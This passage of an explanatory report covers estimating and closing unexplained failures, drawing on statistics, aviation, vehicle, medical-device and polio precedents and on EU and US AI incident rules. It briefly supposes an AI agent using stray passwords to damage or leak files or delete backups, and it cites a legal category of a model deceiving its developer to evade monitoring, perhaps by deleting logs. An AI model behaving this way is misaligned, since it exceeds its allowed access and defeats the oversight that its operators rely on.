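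The background rate of unexplained cases is usually unknown because it depends on the logs, the investigators, their access to the system and how long they spend on each case. A rate from another company may be wrong for any of these reasons. The agent's own history is no more reliable, since earlier versions may have had the same failure mode. Their unexplained cases would then raise the background rate and make the current rate look normal.

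A comparison system could supply the missing figure. The evaluator could run a second copy of the agent in an environment where stray passwords don't work. Both copies should have the same tasks, logging and investigators, and the investigators shouldn't know which copy a failure came from. A comparison system may already exist. For example, Toyota's cars with mechanical throttles showed how many complaints of unintended acceleration arose without electronic throttles.

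The comparison needs a lot of data. If 15 of the agent's failures are unexplained and an equally long run of the comparison system has ten, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 21% of the time. Running the comparison system for ten times as long would give a much more precise estimate of the background rate. The two systems' logs must also be equally good, because better logs for the comparison system would leave fewer of its failures unexplained and make the agent look suspicious.

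A team that can't build a comparison system could give its investigators 40 old failures with known causes, after removing details from the logs until they are no more detailed than those of the new failures. The number the investigators fail to explain is an estimate of the background number of unexplained cases. The estimate will be too low if the old failures are unusually easy to explain, which is likely, since somebody has already explained them.

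### Failure types that nobody has seen

The client may also worry about failure modes that nobody has listed. The evaluator can estimate the probability that the next failure will be of a new type using Good-Turing estimation, a simple method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It bases the estimate on the number of types that have appeared exactly once. Biologists can use the same method for undiscovered species.

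Suppose she sorts her 34 explained failures by their exact mechanism and finds four mechanisms that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next run will fail in a new way is

$$\frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{runs}} = \frac{4}{20{,}000} = 0.02\%,$$

or one in 5,000. To see why this works, imagine removing one run from the record and asking whether it would have been a surprise to someone who had seen only the others. The answer is yes for the four runs whose mechanism appeared once, and no for all the rest.

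The six unexplained failures make the count of mechanisms uncertain. If each had a different new mechanism, ten mechanisms would have appeared once, and the estimate would rise to 0.05%. If all six shared a single new mechanism, the estimate would stay at 0.02%, because that mechanism would have appeared six times. The low estimate would then be correct for how often new mechanisms will appear, but it would give no reason to worry less about the mechanism behind the six failures.

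The estimate also needs a margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds whatever the mix of types. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error after $N$ observations is no more than

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}.$$

With 20,000 runs, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence only that new failure types will appear in fewer than about 3.6% of runs, even though her estimate is 0.02%.

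#### From software testing to AI agents

Marcel Böhme brought this approach to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats testing as the discovery of species. In fuzzing, a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records new behaviour, such as reaching code that no earlier input had reached. If few behaviours have appeared only once, the next input is unlikely to reveal a new one, and the tester has some basis for stopping. In 2021 Böhme and two colleagues showed that the usual estimators substantially understate the remaining risk when the fuzzer uses its discoveries to change the inputs it generates, because the estimators assume that every input comes from the same source.

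The first applications to AI are recent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the Good-Turing estimate to machine learning systems when the tester has fixed the sample size in advance. But developers tend to keep checking the results and stop when they look good enough, which makes a bound designed for a fixed sample too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks.

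The method works like a series of bets. In the simplest version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new failure type is below 0.1% per run. Each run without a new failure type multiplies her money by 1.001, and each run with one divides it by 1,000. If the true chance is 0.1% or more, the bet is at best fair, so the probability that she ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. If she reaches $20, the developer can therefore rule out a chance of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence. If no new failure types appear, she gets there after 2,998 runs, almost exactly the 3,000 that the rule of three requires.

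But a single new type early in testing would ruin this gambler. Li and colleagues therefore average over many bets of different sizes and starting times, so that the later bets can still grow after the common failures have appeared. This works because the chance of a new type can only fall as testers discover more types.

The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model identified failures in the sessions, and the researchers grouped these into 538 types. They then simulated testing 1,000 times by drawing sessions at random. The chance that the next session would contain a new type of failure began at about 15% and fell slowly. Establishing that this chance was below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions. Their bound was still tighter than the standard Good-Turing bounds, and it held throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of the simulations.

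A 10% chance of a new kind of failure is high, but the figure depends on how finely the researchers divided the failures. With about 1,000 candidate failed sessions and 538 types, the average type had appeared at most about twice. Broader types would have produced a lower figure without making any agent safer. Li and colleagues also note that their bound doesn't account for how much harm a failure does, so a rare type that deletes a company's database counts the same as one that misnames a file.

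One suggestion is to count a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not have prevented it, which gives the result a practical meaning. Testing must also resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way. Checking fewer failures by hand requires more sessions. In one version of the method, an automatic labeller cut the number of verified labels needed from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

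The bound can apply to a particular suspected mode as well as to new types in general. If no failure seen so far came from a stray password, stray passwords can't cause failures more often than all the unseen types combined. But this holds only if a reviewer would have recognised a stray-password failure, and the evaluator can't say that about her six unexplained cases. She would have to count each one as a possible new type or find out what caused it.

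### When a later crash explains an earlier one

Sometimes an unexplained case makes sense only after another one happens. On March 3, 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, rolled to the right on its approach to Colorado Springs and dived into the ground, killing all 25 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reported in December 1992 that it could not determine the cause. It thought the most likely explanations were a fault in the controls that roll or turn the aircraft, or an unusually severe air disturbance near the mountains. The flight recorder stored only five kinds of data, which did not include the position of the rudder, the movable surface on the tail that turns the nose left or right.

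On September 8, 1994, USAir flight 427, another 737, rolled to the left near Pittsburgh and crashed, killing all 132 people on board. Its recorder did not store the rudder's position either, but it held more data than the one on flight 585. In June 1996, the crew of a third 737, Eastwind Airlines flight 517, regained control after a sudden roll, so investigators could interview the pilots and examine an undamaged aircraft.

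Later that year, investigators chilled the rudder control valve from flight 427 and injected hot hydraulic fluid. The valve jammed. Further analysis showed that this kind of jam could make the rudder move in the opposite direction to the pilot's pedal input. In March 1999, the NTSB concluded that this had most likely happened on flight 427. In 2001, it issued a revised report attributing the crash of flight 585 to the same fault.

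The NTSB also found that the valve could jam without leaving obvious physical evidence. An undamaged valve in the wreckage of flight 585 was therefore not good evidence that the rudder had worked properly. The investigators in 1992 could hardly have known this, because nobody had yet made the valve fail in this way.

The new explanation for flight 585 is still partly an inference from similarity. Investigators found that computer simulations of a reversed rudder matched the plane's recorded movements, but they had no recording of the rudder itself. Boeing had also disputed the evidence for flight 427, arguing that the crew might have pressed the wrong pedal. The case for a rudder fault is strong mainly because three events fitted it and a test had shown how it could happen.

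Two crashes were too few for a statistical comparison to prove much, but it helped that the NTSB had left the cause of flight 585 undetermined, with a control fault among the possible causes. If it had blamed the wind, the crash would have been wrongly counted as a resolved case that the rudder had not caused. If the evaluator's agent later causes a failure that she can trace to a stray password, she should search the logs of the six old cases for the other traces that failure left. She can do that only if she has kept those logs and hasn't already attributed the six cases to vague instructions.

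## How safety agencies close and reopen unresolved cases

The evaluator can't keep working on six failures forever. Safety agencies also have to stop at some point, and they have different ways to close a case they haven't fully explained. Most of these don't involve concluding that the suspected failure is absent, though polio certification does.

| Decision | What it asserts | What brings the case back |
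|---|---|---|
| NHTSA closes a car defect investigation | The evidence doesn't justify further action now | New information, if NHTSA chooses to act on it |
| NHTSA denies a petition to investigate | An investigation would probably not lead to a recall order | New information, if NHTSA chooses to act on it |
| Air accident investigators report an undetermined cause | The evidence doesn't establish any one cause | New and significant evidence |
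| A manufacturer reports "cause not established" for a medical device | It investigated and couldn't find the cause | New information, which it has to report |
| A commission certifies a region free of wild polio | The virus no longer circulates there | Evidence that it never stopped, or has started again |

### Closing a case without clearing the car

NHTSA starts a formal defect investigation with a preliminary evaluation and moves to an engineering analysis if it needs more tests or information. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), investigations usually end when the manufacturer agrees to a recall before the agency makes a formal finding. If there isn't enough evidence of a safety defect, NHTSA closes the case and does nothing more unless relevant new information appears. A safety defect must create an unreasonable risk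 of a crash, injury or death, so a real fault may not qualify.

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon lets an owner move a car short distances with a phone app. In January 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24033) of crashes while the feature was in use. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the two-page summary that closed the case in April 2026, lists 159 incidents among an estimated 2.6 million cars. Of the incidents, 97 were crashes, and none caused an injury.

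The summary gives a specific cause for only three incidents. In two, snow blocked the cameras and the car didn't detect the blockage. In the third, the car failed to yield to a gate arm. For almost all the incidents, NHTSA wrote only that the system "or person using the app" had failed to detect or respond to the surroundings, which leaves open whether the software or the user was at fault.

Tesla sent out six software updates during the investigation. Four improved the detection of blocked cameras, one improved the response to moving gates, and one added another way of detecting objects. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* (2026) reports that NHTSA found the updates adequate. But the agency said it closed the investigation because the incidents were rare and minor, and its summary doesn't compare crash rates before and after the updates.

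NHTSA could close the case without separating software failures from user errors because the risk would be low even if the software had caused every incident. The agency said there had been millions of Summon sessions. If there were two million and the software caused all 159 incidents, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about one in 11,000 sessions. No injuries were reported, so the upper bound on the injury rate would be about one in 670,000 sessions, assuming that any injury would have been reported.

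Electrek adds that Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under NHTSA's crash-reporting order when the investigation began. Tesla may have been following the rules, because the order generally covers crashes involving driver-assistance systems only when they have more serious consequences, such as an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. According to the summary, 82 of the 97 crashes came from Tesla's own data, so an analyst who relied on the mandatory reports would have missed them.

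NHTSA ended the summary by warning that closure "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist." Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) reports that the agency used nearly the same words that month about steering wheels. Two Model Y owners had received cars without the bolt that holds the steering wheel on, and NHTSA found no other examples among about 120,000 cars. The agency attaches the same warning to a fault with 159 incidents and to one with two, so the warning doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is.

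An agency's reasons for closing a case are a better guide to whether a failure mode is absent. In September 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of rear-view camera wiring in Honda pickup trucks, which Honda had already recalled once. According to CNA's *US closes rear-view camera probe into more than 129,000 Honda vehicles*, the agency surveyed owners, inspected selected trucks and tested the wiring's durability. It found no camera failures from damaged wiring and didn't expect the part to fail within a reasonable vehicle lifetime. It couldn't link most of the reports to the suspected fault, but the physical tests didn't depend on explaining those reports. The Honda investigation came much closer than the Summon closure to showing that a failure mode is absent.

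### Turning down a petition

Anyone can ask NHTSA to open a defect investigation. The agency's regulation once referred to a "reasonable possibility" that the requested order would be issued. In 1995, NHTSA deleted that phrase and made clear that it could also consider its resources, its priorities and its chances of winning in court.

A denial is therefore partly a prediction of what an investigation would find. In July 2026, NHTSA denied a petition about door releases in the 2022 Tesla Model 3 because it thought further investigation was unlikely to find a safety defect. The chance of finding a defect depends on how likely the defect is to exist and how likely an investigation is to detect it if it does. A 5% chance could mean that a defect is 5% likely and certain to be found, or 50% likely with a one in ten chance of being detected. Either could justify a denial, but an owner should worry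 much more in the second case.

NHTSA can also decline to investigate a hazard it takes seriously, as it did with the door petition. A Model 3's electric door handles stop working when the car loses power, and the manual release in front has no label. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the petition, a release that is hard to find could lead to death or severe injury in an emergency. But the agency knew of only one relevant complaint among about 179,000 cars, and no existing standard covered the petitioner's concern. It had instead agreed to begin work on a possible rule for all vehicles.

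NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) rejected a request for a recall of Tesla's Model S, X and 3 cars over sudden acceleration. NHTSA reviewed 217 crashes and had recorder data, vehicle logs or video for 118 of them. It found no case in which a car had accelerated without pressure on the accelerator pedal. The agency also requested the service histories of 204 vehicles and found relevant faults in only two. In both, the car had cut power to the motor.

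NHTSA concluded that pedal misapplication had caused the sudden-acceleration crashes in the complaints, although it had data for only 118 of the 217. It found no vehicle fault in those 118, which puts the upper bound on the fault rate at 2.5%. If the other 99 crashes were similar, at most two or three of them would have involved a fault. That is a fair assumption for crashes that lacked data because the complaint arrived late, since the date of a complaint has little to do with the cause of a crash. But late arrival seems to account for only 19 of the 99, and the data for the other 80 were unavailable.

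The petitioner had also submitted a theory by Ronald Belt, the critic of the 1989 study, that a faulty switch had made a brake pedal act like an accelerator. Belt had relied on a recorder report in which a software error reversed the sign of the acceleration, so speeding up looked like slowing down. The report's other readings, including the car's speed, contradicted the acceleration readings. Tesla later corrected the software.

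In 2023, NHTSA received another petition to reopen the case because of a possible electronic flaw. The agency refused in a decision dated December 4, 2026, finding no basis for connecting the theory to the reported incidents, as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*. By then the file listed 336 complaints, which included reports of 94 injuries and three deaths, according to AutoSpies' *Feds Slam The Door On Tesla Sudden Acceleration Claims* (2026). One reliable recording of a car accelerating without anyone pressing the pedal would have been better evidence than many more such complaints.

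Blaming drivers doesn't explain why they press the wrong pedal. In March 2026, NHTSA denied a petition that blamed the design of Tesla's controls. According to Teslarati, the agency's reasons included that other electric cars have similar systems and that the cars had responded appropriately to their drivers. An appropriate response is evidence that the electronics worked, but it has no bearing on whether the controls make mistakes more likely.

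An agency needs to know why it closed a case to reopen it sensibly. National Law Review describes an audit that found poor records were hampering NHTSA's review of its own earlier decisions. According to Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA On Failure To Meet Deadlines For Safety Investigations*, 33 of the 35 investigations from 2018 to 2021 sampled in a later audit had missed their deadlines. The target for a preliminary evaluation was 120 days, but the Summon case took 452. The auditors' recommendations included recording the reasons for not opening an investigation and justifying any decision to continue or close an overdue one, according to Automotive Fleet.

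### Undetermined causes in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to its founding convention. ICAO explains that the country in charge of an investigation should publish a final report within 12 months if possible and otherwise issue an interim statement. The law firm DAC Beachcroft cites industry data showing that only 57% of 269 accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report. An analyst should count the other 115 or so as open instead of unexplained, because a missing report doesn't necessarily mean the accident was hard to explain.

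Investigators who finish without finding a cause can say so. Malaysia's 2018 report on flight MH370, which disappeared in 2014 with 239 people on board, said the team could not determine the real cause of the disappearance. Most of the aircraft, including its recorders, was still missing.

Investigators can often explain only part of an accident. In reports on small aircraft, the NTSB commonly gives the probable cause as a loss of engine power for reasons it could not determine, after examining the engine and finding nothing wrong. Someone using these reports to decide whether a particular fuel-pump fault is absent should count such a case as a possible occurrence, even though it has an official probable cause.

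Annex 13 requires a country to reopen a closed investigation if new and significant evidence becomes available, whereas NHTSA only reserves the right to act. But the country usually decides what is significant, and it may have an airline or an air traffic service to protect. In March 2026, ICAO (2026) adopted new standards to stop conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations.

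Under its rules, the NTSB never officially closes an investigation. Anyone may submit relevant new evidence. A party to the investigation, or someone else with a direct interest, can also petition the board to change its findings. The petitioner must either present new evidence and explain why it wasn't available earlier, or show that the findings were wrong. The NTSB reversed its conclusion on United flight 585 after new evidence came from other aircraft.

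The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) doesn't change its findings just because a petitioner offers another explanation. It attributed the 1996 crash of TWA flight 800 to a fuel tank explosion. In 2013, a group that included former investigators petitioned the board to reconsider, arguing from radar data and witness accounts that something had detonated outside the aircraft. The NTSB denied the petition in 2014 because the group had not shown that the original findings were wrong.

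### Cause codes for medical devices

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about certain malfunctions. They use standard codes to report the results of their investigation. One group of codes covers the findings and includes "no device problem found" and "no findings available". A separate group covers the conclusion and includes "cause not established".

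A report can combine these codes. If a company tests a returned insulin pump and it works normally, the company may report "no device problem found". It may still choose the conclusion "cause not established" because it can't explain why the patient received too much insulin. If the hospital threw the pump away, the company may choose the same conclusion without having examined the pump. Counting only the conclusions therefore groups cases where testing found no cause with cases where the device was never tested.

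The way unexamined cases are counted can greatly change an estimate of how common a fault is. Suppose a company receives 1,000 complaints about a pump, examines the 300 pumps that customers return, and finds a certain fault in six. The rate is 0.6% of all complaints but 2% of the examined pumps. If every unreturned pump also had the fault, the rate would be 70.6% of all complaints.

A finding of "no device problem found" is also only as reliable as the test behind it. A pump may work on a bench and fail in a patient's pocket, just as an aircraft part may work on the ground and fail in flight. If the manufacturer later learns something it should have reported, it must send the FDA a supplement, normally within 30 days.

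### Declaring polio absent

Polio programmes do declare absence. Independent commissions certify that wild (naturally occurring) poliovirus has stopped circulating in one of the World Health Organization's six regions. They have required at least three years without local transmission and evidence that surveillance would have detected any. They certified the Americas in 1994 and, most recently, Africa in August 2020. A global commission has also declared two of the three types of wild poliovirus eradicated.

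Finding the virus is hard because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. Health workers therefore look for every child under 15 with acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limpness of the limbs that has several causes. They should collect two stool samples from each such child, at least 24 hours apart and within 14 days of the paralysis starting, and a laboratory tests the samples for poliovirus.

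The programme checks that this search is working by counting children whose paralysis has another cause. The minimum standard is one such case a year per 100,000 children under 15, and high-risk countries aim for at least two. A district with a million children under 15 should therefore report at least ten a year. If it reports none, probably nobody is looking for cases. The programme also requires adequate stool samples in at least 80% of cases.

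Suppose surveillance detects 80% of paralytic polio cases. Each infection then has only a 0.4% chance of detection, and a clean record rules out, at 95% confidence, only a chain of more than about 750 infections:

$$0.996^{n} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \approx 750.$$

This is one reason the commissions wait for years. A virus that keeps spreading for three years will usually infect far more than 750 people, so a long period without detected cases is much better evidence than a short one. But the calculation assumes that every infection has the same chance of detection.

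#### Polio-compatible cases

Some children's samples arrive late or not at all. If the virus hasn't been found in any available samples, health workers examine the child again about 60 days after the paralysis began. A child who has recovered doesn't count as a polio case. If the child still has weakness, has died or can't be found, a panel of experts reviews the records. The panel may decide that the illness was something else, but if it can't rule out polio, it classifies the case as "polio-compatible".

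The polio eradication programme treats a polio-compatible case as a failure of surveillance, because adequate samples would normally have shown whether the patient had polio. A commission can still certify a region with a few such cases as polio-free, after considering how many there are and whether they cluster in one place or period.

To see why clusters matter, suppose that 850 of 1,000 paralysed children have adequate samples, all negative, and that experts classify ten of the others as polio-compatible. If all ten had polio, about 2,000 people would have been infected. But if each child with polio had an 85% chance of giving adequate samples, it would be almost impossible for all ten to lack them. Scattered compatible cases therefore do little to weaken the conclusion that polio is absent. But if all ten came from one district where samples always arrive too late, the 850 negative results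 from elsewhere would be weak evidence that the district was free of polio.

#### When the virus came back

In September 2015, the World Health Organization removed Nigeria from its list of polio-endemic countries after more than a year without a case. This was a weaker step than certification. In August 2016, Nigeria reported wild polio in the northeastern state of Borno, and four children had the disease by the end of the outbreak. The closest known relative of their virus was last seen in Borno in 2011, so the virus had been spreading undetected for about five years.

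Nigeria's national polio surveillance figures had met the standards, but they were averages that masked gaps in Borno. Boko Haram's insurgency had kept health workers out of large parts of the state, where the probability of detecting a case was close to zero. Africa was certified free of wild polio four years after the last case in Borno.

A search for paralysis can also miss poliovirus in a vaccinated population. In 2013, Israel found wild poliovirus in its sewage and kept finding it for months, yet no children were paralysed. The country had been using an injected vaccine that protects people from paralysis but doesn't reliably stop them from carrying the virus. Sewage testing could detect the virus without anyone becoming ill.

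Wild polio has also returned to certified regions from outside. Tajikistan had more than 450 cases in 2010, eight years after Europe's certification, and genetic tests traced the virus to India. Malawi and Mozambique had nine cases between them in 2021 and 2022, from a virus traced to Pakistan. The regions kept their certificates because the virus was imported and the outbreaks ended. Certification is a claim that local transmission has stopped, so it doesn't rule out cases from imported virus.

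### The cost of a wrong conclusion

How sure an agency needs to be depends on what happens if it is wrong. Let $p$ be the remaining probability that the failure mode exists, $L$ the loss from wrongly declaring it absent, and $C$ the cost of needlessly continuing an investigation or restriction. Declaring it absent has an expected cost of $pL$, and continuing has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. Declaring absence is therefore cheaper when

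$$p < \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

After the evaluator's staged runs, the chance that her agent had the stray-password mode was 2.4%. If a needless restriction would cost her client $50,000 and a wrong clearance $500,000, the threshold for clearing the agent is 9.1%, so the client should use it. If the agent handles medical records and a wrong clearance would cost $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and the same evidence is not enough to clear it.

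The formula also limits how much more investigation is worth spending money on. In the $500,000 case, clearing the agent has an expected loss of $12,000, so even a perfect investigation would be worth no more than that. This limit partly justifies NHTSA's practice of denying petitions that are unlikely to lead to a defect finding. But the limit grows with the possible harm, so a low chance of finding a defect is not enough reason to stop when the defect could kill people.

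NHTSA follows a similar rule in the generic risk matrix it uses to help decide what to investigate. The matrix has five frequency levels and three ratings: G, Y and R, presumably for green, yellow and red. A fault that could kill or severely injure people without much warning gets a Y at the lowest frequency and an R at the next. A fault that causes only minor injuries gets a G at every frequency except the highest, where it gets a Y.

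More severe harms require a lower upper bound on the failure rate, which takes more data. If a client accepts one failure in 1,000 runs when each failure wastes an hour of work, the same expected loss allows only one in a million when each wastes 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, the client then needs about three million runs without a failure, up from about 3,000.

General Motors' ignition switches show how much harm a wrong decision can do. In 2007, an NHTSA panel decided not to investigate airbags that had failed to open in Chevrolet Cobalts and Saturn Ions. The agency had 29 complaints and knew of four fatal crashes, but the panel saw no clear trend. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The company began its recall in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

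A manufacturer may also supply false evidence of safety. The airbag maker Takata falsified test data from 2000 onwards, which hid a design defect. A document published by the Senate Commerce Committee links the airbags to 15 deaths and more than 220 injuries in the United States as of 2018. A regulator that used Takata's tests to estimate the remaining risk would have underestimated it, even if its calculations were correct.

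Acting on a correct declaration of absence can also cause harm. After the global commission declared wild type 2 poliovirus eradicated in 2015, countries removed the type 2 strain from their routine oral vaccine because this live, weakened virus can occasionally regain its ability to paralyse. But the vaccine strain was already spreading in some places, and children born after the change had less protection against it. Outbreaks of this vaccine-derived virus have since paralysed more than 3,000 children. The commission was right about wild type 2, which has not returned, but the decision to change the vaccine also depended on the vaccine-derived virus, which the declaration did not cover.

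### Safeguards that work whatever the cause

Sometimes an agency can reduce the harm without finding the cause. In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries overheated on two Boeing 787s within ten days, and regulators grounded all 50 aircraft then in service. Boeing changed the battery to address several groups of possible causes and put it in a sealed steel box that vented outside the aircraft. The US regulator let the 787 fly again that April, although investigators still did not know what had started the failures.

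A year after the grounding, a battery cell overheated on a parked 787 in Tokyo. The failure mode still existed, but the new design contained the damage. The regulator had accepted that cells might still overheat because it no longer expected an overheated cell to endanger the aircraft.

A safeguard allows a higher failure rate only to the extent that it prevents the resulting harm. If the highest tolerable rate without a safeguard is $r$, and the safeguard prevents a share $s$ of the harm, the tolerable rate becomes

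$$\frac{r}{1-s}.$$

If the evaluator's client keeps backups that restore 99% of damaged files, the tolerable rate of file damage rises from 0.1% to 10%. The backups would not help if the agent used the password to read a confidential file and send it to someone, or if the password also let the agent delete the backups.

A safeguard may also miss the cases in dispute. Tesla's brake override, like the one on later Toyotas, cuts or limits the motor's power when someone presses both pedals. A brake override protects a driver who brakes while a fault opens the throttle, but not one who is pressing only the accelerator. Tesla's pedal-misapplication software can cut power when the car's sensors detect a likely collision. This should help whether the signal to accelerate comes from the driver pressing the wrong pedal or from a faulty sensor, so the dispute over the cause matters less.

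According to NHTSA, this software activated in about 13% of the sudden-acceleration crashes with log data. Its original version was designed for cars moving straight forward or backward, but most of the crashes involved sharp steering. The 13% is not a success rate, because crashes that the software prevented entirely would not be in the sample. To measure how much harm the software prevents, Tesla would also need to count the times it activated without a crash and estimate how many of those times the car would otherwise have crashed.

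## What AI incident rules require when no cause is found

Laws on AI incidents are much newer than the rules for cars and aircraft. They mostly cover the first days after an incident, specifying who must report it, to whom and how soon. They contain far less about incidents that nobody can explain.

The main EU, California and New York rules don't require a developer to know what made an AI system fail before reporting an incident. Whether the system caused the harm is a separate question. If a recruitment system rejects nearly every applicant over 50, it clearly caused the rejections, even if nobody ever learns what made it do so.

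| Rule | What a report depends on | If no cause is found | How the case ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A likely link between the system and the harm | Not addressed | A complete report, with no standard for closure and no rule on reopening |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | A likely link between the model and the harm | The developer records what it doesn't know | A final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved |
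| California's SB 53 | An event that fits one of four definitions | Not addressed | No standard for closure, though the developer may amend its report |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same definitions as California | Not addressed | No standard for closure |

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring and credit scoring. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

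The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, a suspected link is enough and the limit is ten days. The limit is two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure and for breaches that harm people across several EU countries.

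The provider can meet a deadline by sending an incomplete report and following it with a complete one. The article doesn't define what makes a report complete when the cause is still unknown. The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Without a known cause, the corrective action would have to limit the harm whatever started the failure, as the steel box around the Boeing 787's battery does.

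The national authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, so it will usually have to act before anyone has found a root cause. Under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, the authority decides whether a product presents a serious risk based on the nature of the hazard and its likelihood. An upper bound on the failure rate is useful evidence for that decision, and the authority can calculate one without knowing the cause.

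#### How likely the link must be

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a malfunction as the cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without it. If "probably" means more likely than not, a provider could leave a whole group of cases unreported, even when together they are strong evidence against its system.

Suppose ten workers are seriously injured in separate accidents near machines that an AI system controls, and each accident has a 20% chance of being the system's fault. No single accident would pass a "more likely than not" test. But on average the system would have caused about two of them, and if the accidents are independent, there is an 89% chance it caused at least one. The law's own phrase, "reasonable likelihood", could cover a 20% chance. The final guidance could keep such cases from being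 missed by telling providers to assess similar unexplained cases together.

The draft also excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by users. A provider that blames an unexplained incident on user error would therefore have no duty to report it, and the authority might never learn of it. The British Post Office blamed its subpostmasters in the same way for years. Article 73 leaves the first decision to the provider, so the people harmed bear the consequences when it wrongly blames the user. In fatal cases, the law shifts more of the burden of uncertainty to the provider by requiring it to report on suspicion alone.

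Under the draft, the company using the system takes over the provider's duties if it can't reach the provider within 24 hours. It would then have to investigate, probably without access to the model.

#### Keeping the evidence intact

A provider must tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. It doesn't need their permission. The draft guidance's examples of such alterations include updating the software of the parts involved, changing log files, overwriting training data and switching off monitoring tools. An investigator who wants to remove a suspected cause and rerun the task can do so on a copy, leaving the original unchanged.

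The restriction applies to investigations after a report, so it does little to stop a company from deleting logs on schedule before anyone notices the incident. Other articles of the Act require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, which would help when a complaint arrives six weeks late, but the EU has postponed those articles.

#### When the rules start to apply

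The European Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September, and its announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), invited comments until 7 November. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the EU amended the Act in July 2026, reports that there was still no final version. Providers therefore can't yet rely on the draft's test of causation or its list of alterations.

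The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, states that compliance was harder than expected because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the rules for classifying high-risk systems and most duties of their providers now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

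Article 73 is in a different chapter, and its original start date was August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", have a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply.

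The Code's third draft called for a "root cause analysis", and Ezell and colleagues objected that the EU had not described how to conduct one or what information to use. The final Code partly addresses this by requiring the analysis to describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It still doesn't explain how to test a suspected cause or how sure the developer must be before naming it.

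The first report, due within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, doesn't have to include a root cause analysis. While an incident is unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. If the developer lacks some of the required information, it must say so in the report. The Code is therefore the only one of these rules that plainly allows a developer to report that it doesn't know the cause.

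The Code doesn't define "resolved", however. If an incident is resolved once the harm stops, the final report may be due before the developer knows the cause, and the developer may be tempted to present its best guess as a finding. If an incident is resolved only once the developer finds the cause, a case like the evaluator's six unexplained failures could require a new report every four weeks indefinitely. An explicit "undetermined" category would solve both problems if developers had to list the causes they had not excluded.

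The Code also does not provide for reopening a case. Developers must keep their incident records for at least five years, so a case could be re-examined during that time. By comparison, the NTSB revised its finding on United flight 585 ten years after the crash.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, it defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

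- access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that is unauthorised and results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk coming true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The developer has 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

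An incident report under SB 53 needs only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, so a developer can file one without knowing the cause. But three of the law's four definitions of an incident require the developer to connect the event to actual harm, and the law has no equivalent of the EU's "reasonable likelihood" standard. A developer that can't tell whether its model caused an injury could conclude that it has nothing to report. The fourth definition, which covers deception, has a similar weakness. A missing section of a log doesn't demonstrate deception, because the model may have deleted it or the storage may have failed.

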